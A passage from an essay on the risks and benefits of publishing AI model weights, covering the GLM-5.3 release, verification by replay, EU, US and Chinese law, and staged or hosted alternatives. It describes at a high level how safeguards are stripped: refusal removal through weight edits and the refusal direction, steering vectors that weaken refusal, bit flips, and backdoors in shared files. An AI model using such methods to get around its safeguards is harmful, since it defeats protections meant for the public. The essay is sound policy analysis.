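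The result also depends on whether the comparison includes closed models. If attackers can already get the same help by prompting a closed model, releasing an open one helps them less. Comparing gpt-oss with a version of o3 that never refuses assumes that attackers can get all the help o3 is able to give. In practice, they have to get past filters and may lose their accounts. Fasano and colleagues report that the techniques they used on GLM-5.3 did not succeed against Claude with its safeguards. For weight edits, this is partly because Anthropic keeps Claude's weights private, so the comparison doesn't show how well Claude would hold up if its weights were public. It does suggest that a closed model can be much less useful to an attacker than its raw ability would imply.

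The added risk of releasing a model's weights depends partly on how soon another open model would have the same abilities. If one will have them within six months, a developer who withholds its weights may delay their spread by six months at most. A delay that short can still help defenders. In spring 2026, Anthropic gave selected defenders early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could build complex attacks by itself, and they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Within about five months, Z.ai published GLM-5.3, which Fasano and colleagues consider strong in the same kind of work.

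A patch can close a software vulnerability permanently, so even a short delay in releasing weights can have a lasting benefit if people install the patch. Epoch AI's Firefox test shows that a published fix can also reveal how to attack computers that haven't been patched in time. In biology, a warning doesn't lead to a quick fix that everyone can install, so a delay of a few months helps less unless people use it to prepare in other ways.

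### The case for open weights

Much of what researchers know about attacks through activations and weights comes from open models. Because outsiders had the weights, they could find the refusal direction, test published defenses and discover that many of them fail. In an open letter in July 2026, Jensen Huang, the head of NVIDIA, argued that giving a wide community access makes effective safeguards easier to develop. That is plausible for future models, but a flaw discovered in a published model remains in every copy that its owner doesn't replace.

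Open weights also give people control over the models they depend on. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) describes a New Zealand broadcaster building speech models for the Māori language, which has almost no commercial market, and East African farmers diagnosing cassava diseases on phones without a signal. Mozilla campaigns for open technology, and neither example needs a model as capable as GLM-5.3, but they show why renting a model from a company doesn't suit everyone. A company that runs its own copy also doesn't depend on an outside operator who could secretly alter it, though it has to secure its own server and check the files itself.

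Competition is another benefit. Huang points out in the letter that companies and universities can build on an open model without training their own or paying for the best closed ones. Z.ai made a similar argument for GLM-5.3. According to Baptista and Chen, it said advanced defensive tools should be available to small security teams and open-source developers, not just to customers of a few closed companies. Fasano and colleagues, despite their criticism, agree that the model can help defenders.

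Many of the people making these arguments have money at stake. NVIDIA sells the chips that run open models and has agreed to buy Hugging Face. For Moonshot AI, release was a way to spread a model that it couldn't serve to everyone, since other companies can host a model once its weights are public. Krywko (2026), in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, reports that the company stopped taking new subscribers three days after launching Kimi K3 because demand exceeded its computing capacity. Closed developers would lose business to good open models, so their warnings aren't disinterested either.

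### Open weights as an aid to verification

Publishing a model's weights lets customers, or auditors acting for them, check a hosted service by replay. If the developer also publishes signed hashes of the weights, the customer and the service can agree on which version of the model the service should run. When several companies host the same model, a customer can send them the same prompts and look for one whose answers differ from the rest. This comparison doesn't require the customer to run the model, but it can't detect a change that all the companies share, such as a backdoor in the original file.

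Few customers could replay a model the size of GLM-5.3, which would take hundreds of gigabytes of GPU memory, but one auditor could do it for many customers. A closed developer could also give an auditor the weights under contract, which would provide much of the same protection without making edited copies available to everyone. Verification is therefore a strong reason to give independent auditors the weights, but a weaker reason to publish them.

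Publishing weights also helps some attackers who don't run the service, because they can prepare bit flips or steering plugins on a downloaded copy. An operator that serves open weights therefore has more reason to use error-correcting memory and test add-ons, even though its customers can check its answers more easily.

### What the law requires

Developers in the United States largely decide for themselves. 商傳媒 reports that in August 2026 the Trump administration introduced a voluntary framework under which major developers would have new models checked before release. The framework doesn't cover open-source models, and no federal policy required developers to build in particular safeguards. Wright mentions reports in July that the administration was considering banning the use of Chinese open models in the country. According to Mozilla, Washington debated a ban and decided against it.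 A ban could have kept companies from offering these models, but it would have been hard to enforce against a person with a copy at home.

Article 53 of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, exempts developers of free and open-source models from some of the paperwork that other developers must produce. The exemption doesn't apply to models that pose "systemic risk", which Article 51 presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Under Article 55, the developer of such a model must test it, including with adversarial methods, and reduce the risks, whether or not the weights are public.

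The Act is less suited to dealing with people who edit a model afterwards. Guidelines that the European Commission published in July 2025 generally treat someone who modifies a model as the provider of a new one only if the modification takes more than a third of the computing used to train the original. Removing refusal from a 70-billion-parameter model takes a few dollars' worth of computing, which is far below this threshold. The threshold can cover a company that rebuilds a model, but not the cheapest and most common way to remove safeguards.

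China's 2023 interim measures on generative AI apply to services offered to the public in mainland China, and exempt organisations that develop the technology without offering such a service. So they apply more directly to a company that hosts an edited model for Chinese users than to someone who only publishes its weights.

### Options short of full release

Developers can give outsiders some of the benefits of open weights without publishing everything at once.

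| Option | What outsiders can change | What the developer can do about misuse | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full release | Everything | Very little | Nobody can recall the copies |
| Staged access, then release | Little at first, everything later | Change the model or cancel the release during the trial | The trial may miss the problem |
| Hosted fine-tuning | The weights of a copy on the developer's server | Screen data, limit training, filter answers and close accounts | Customers may disguise harmful data |
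| Hosted steering with limits | Activations in their own requests | Restrict the vectors, filter answers and close accounts | Harmless-looking vectors can weaken refusal |
| No release | Only the prompt | Filter answers, close accounts and withdraw the model | Outsiders can't study the model, and thieves may still steal the weights |

Z.ai used staged access for GLM-5.3. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that in August the company delayed releasing the weights for two weeks and gave selected security partners access in controlled environments. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, it then published them under the MIT licence, which lets people modify and redistribute the model with very few conditions. OpenAI and Anthropic instead permanently restrict access to their models that are best at hacking, and organisations must register to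 use them.

The trial gave a few defenders a two-week head start, but it didn't produce safeguards that survived release. Z.ai had added systems to screen requests and monitor the model's work, but users of the weights can leave these out. Fasano and colleagues were also able to remove the refusals that Z.ai had trained into the model. A longer trial would have given defenders more time, but it probably wouldn't have made the safeguards last, since no known method reliably does.

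The value of a trial depends on how likely it is to find a dangerous flaw. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a release would bring 1 unit of benefit a month, and there is a 5% chance that the model has a flaw that would do 100 units of harm. A two-month trial loses 2 units of benefit by delaying the release. If it finds such a flaw half the time and the developer then cancels the release, it prevents 0.05 × 0.5 × 100 = 2.5 units of harm on average, so it is worth running. If it finds the flaw only a fifth of the time, it prevents 1 unit on average and isn't worth running. This is why two weeks with a few friendly partners may be worth much less than a trial that includes people trying to remove the safeguards.

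Hosted fine-tuning can provide such a trial. Casper and colleagues note that a developer planning a later release would usually leave the training data unrestricted, because it wants to see what people will do with the weights. A developer that never intends to publish the weights should screen the data. Developers therefore have to decide whether the service is a test for a release or a permanent alternative to one before they set its rules.

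Casper and colleagues also discuss split deployment, in which users run most of the layers and the developer keeps the rest on its own server. Each new token then needs at least one exchange with the server. If an exchange takes 50 milliseconds, a 1,000-token answer takes at least 50 seconds longer. Attackers have easily reconstructed small hidden portions of small models, but nobody knows how much harder this would be for a large model.

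Hosted steering would let customers adjust a model's tone or style without access to the weights. A developer could remove the refusal direction from each customer's vector, as Aidakhmetov and colleagues did, and cap the vector's length. Neither step would be enough alone, because random vectors can also weaken refusal and a prompt attack can add to the effect of a weak vector. The developer would also have to filter the answers, and could reduce the risk further by offering a fixed menu of vectors it had tested together with prompt attacks.

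Such a service would also need a separate cache for each customer, so that one customer's steering couldn't affect another whose input begins with the same text. It would then have to recompute some of these shared openings. Researchers studying how the model works would still need wider access than the service allows.
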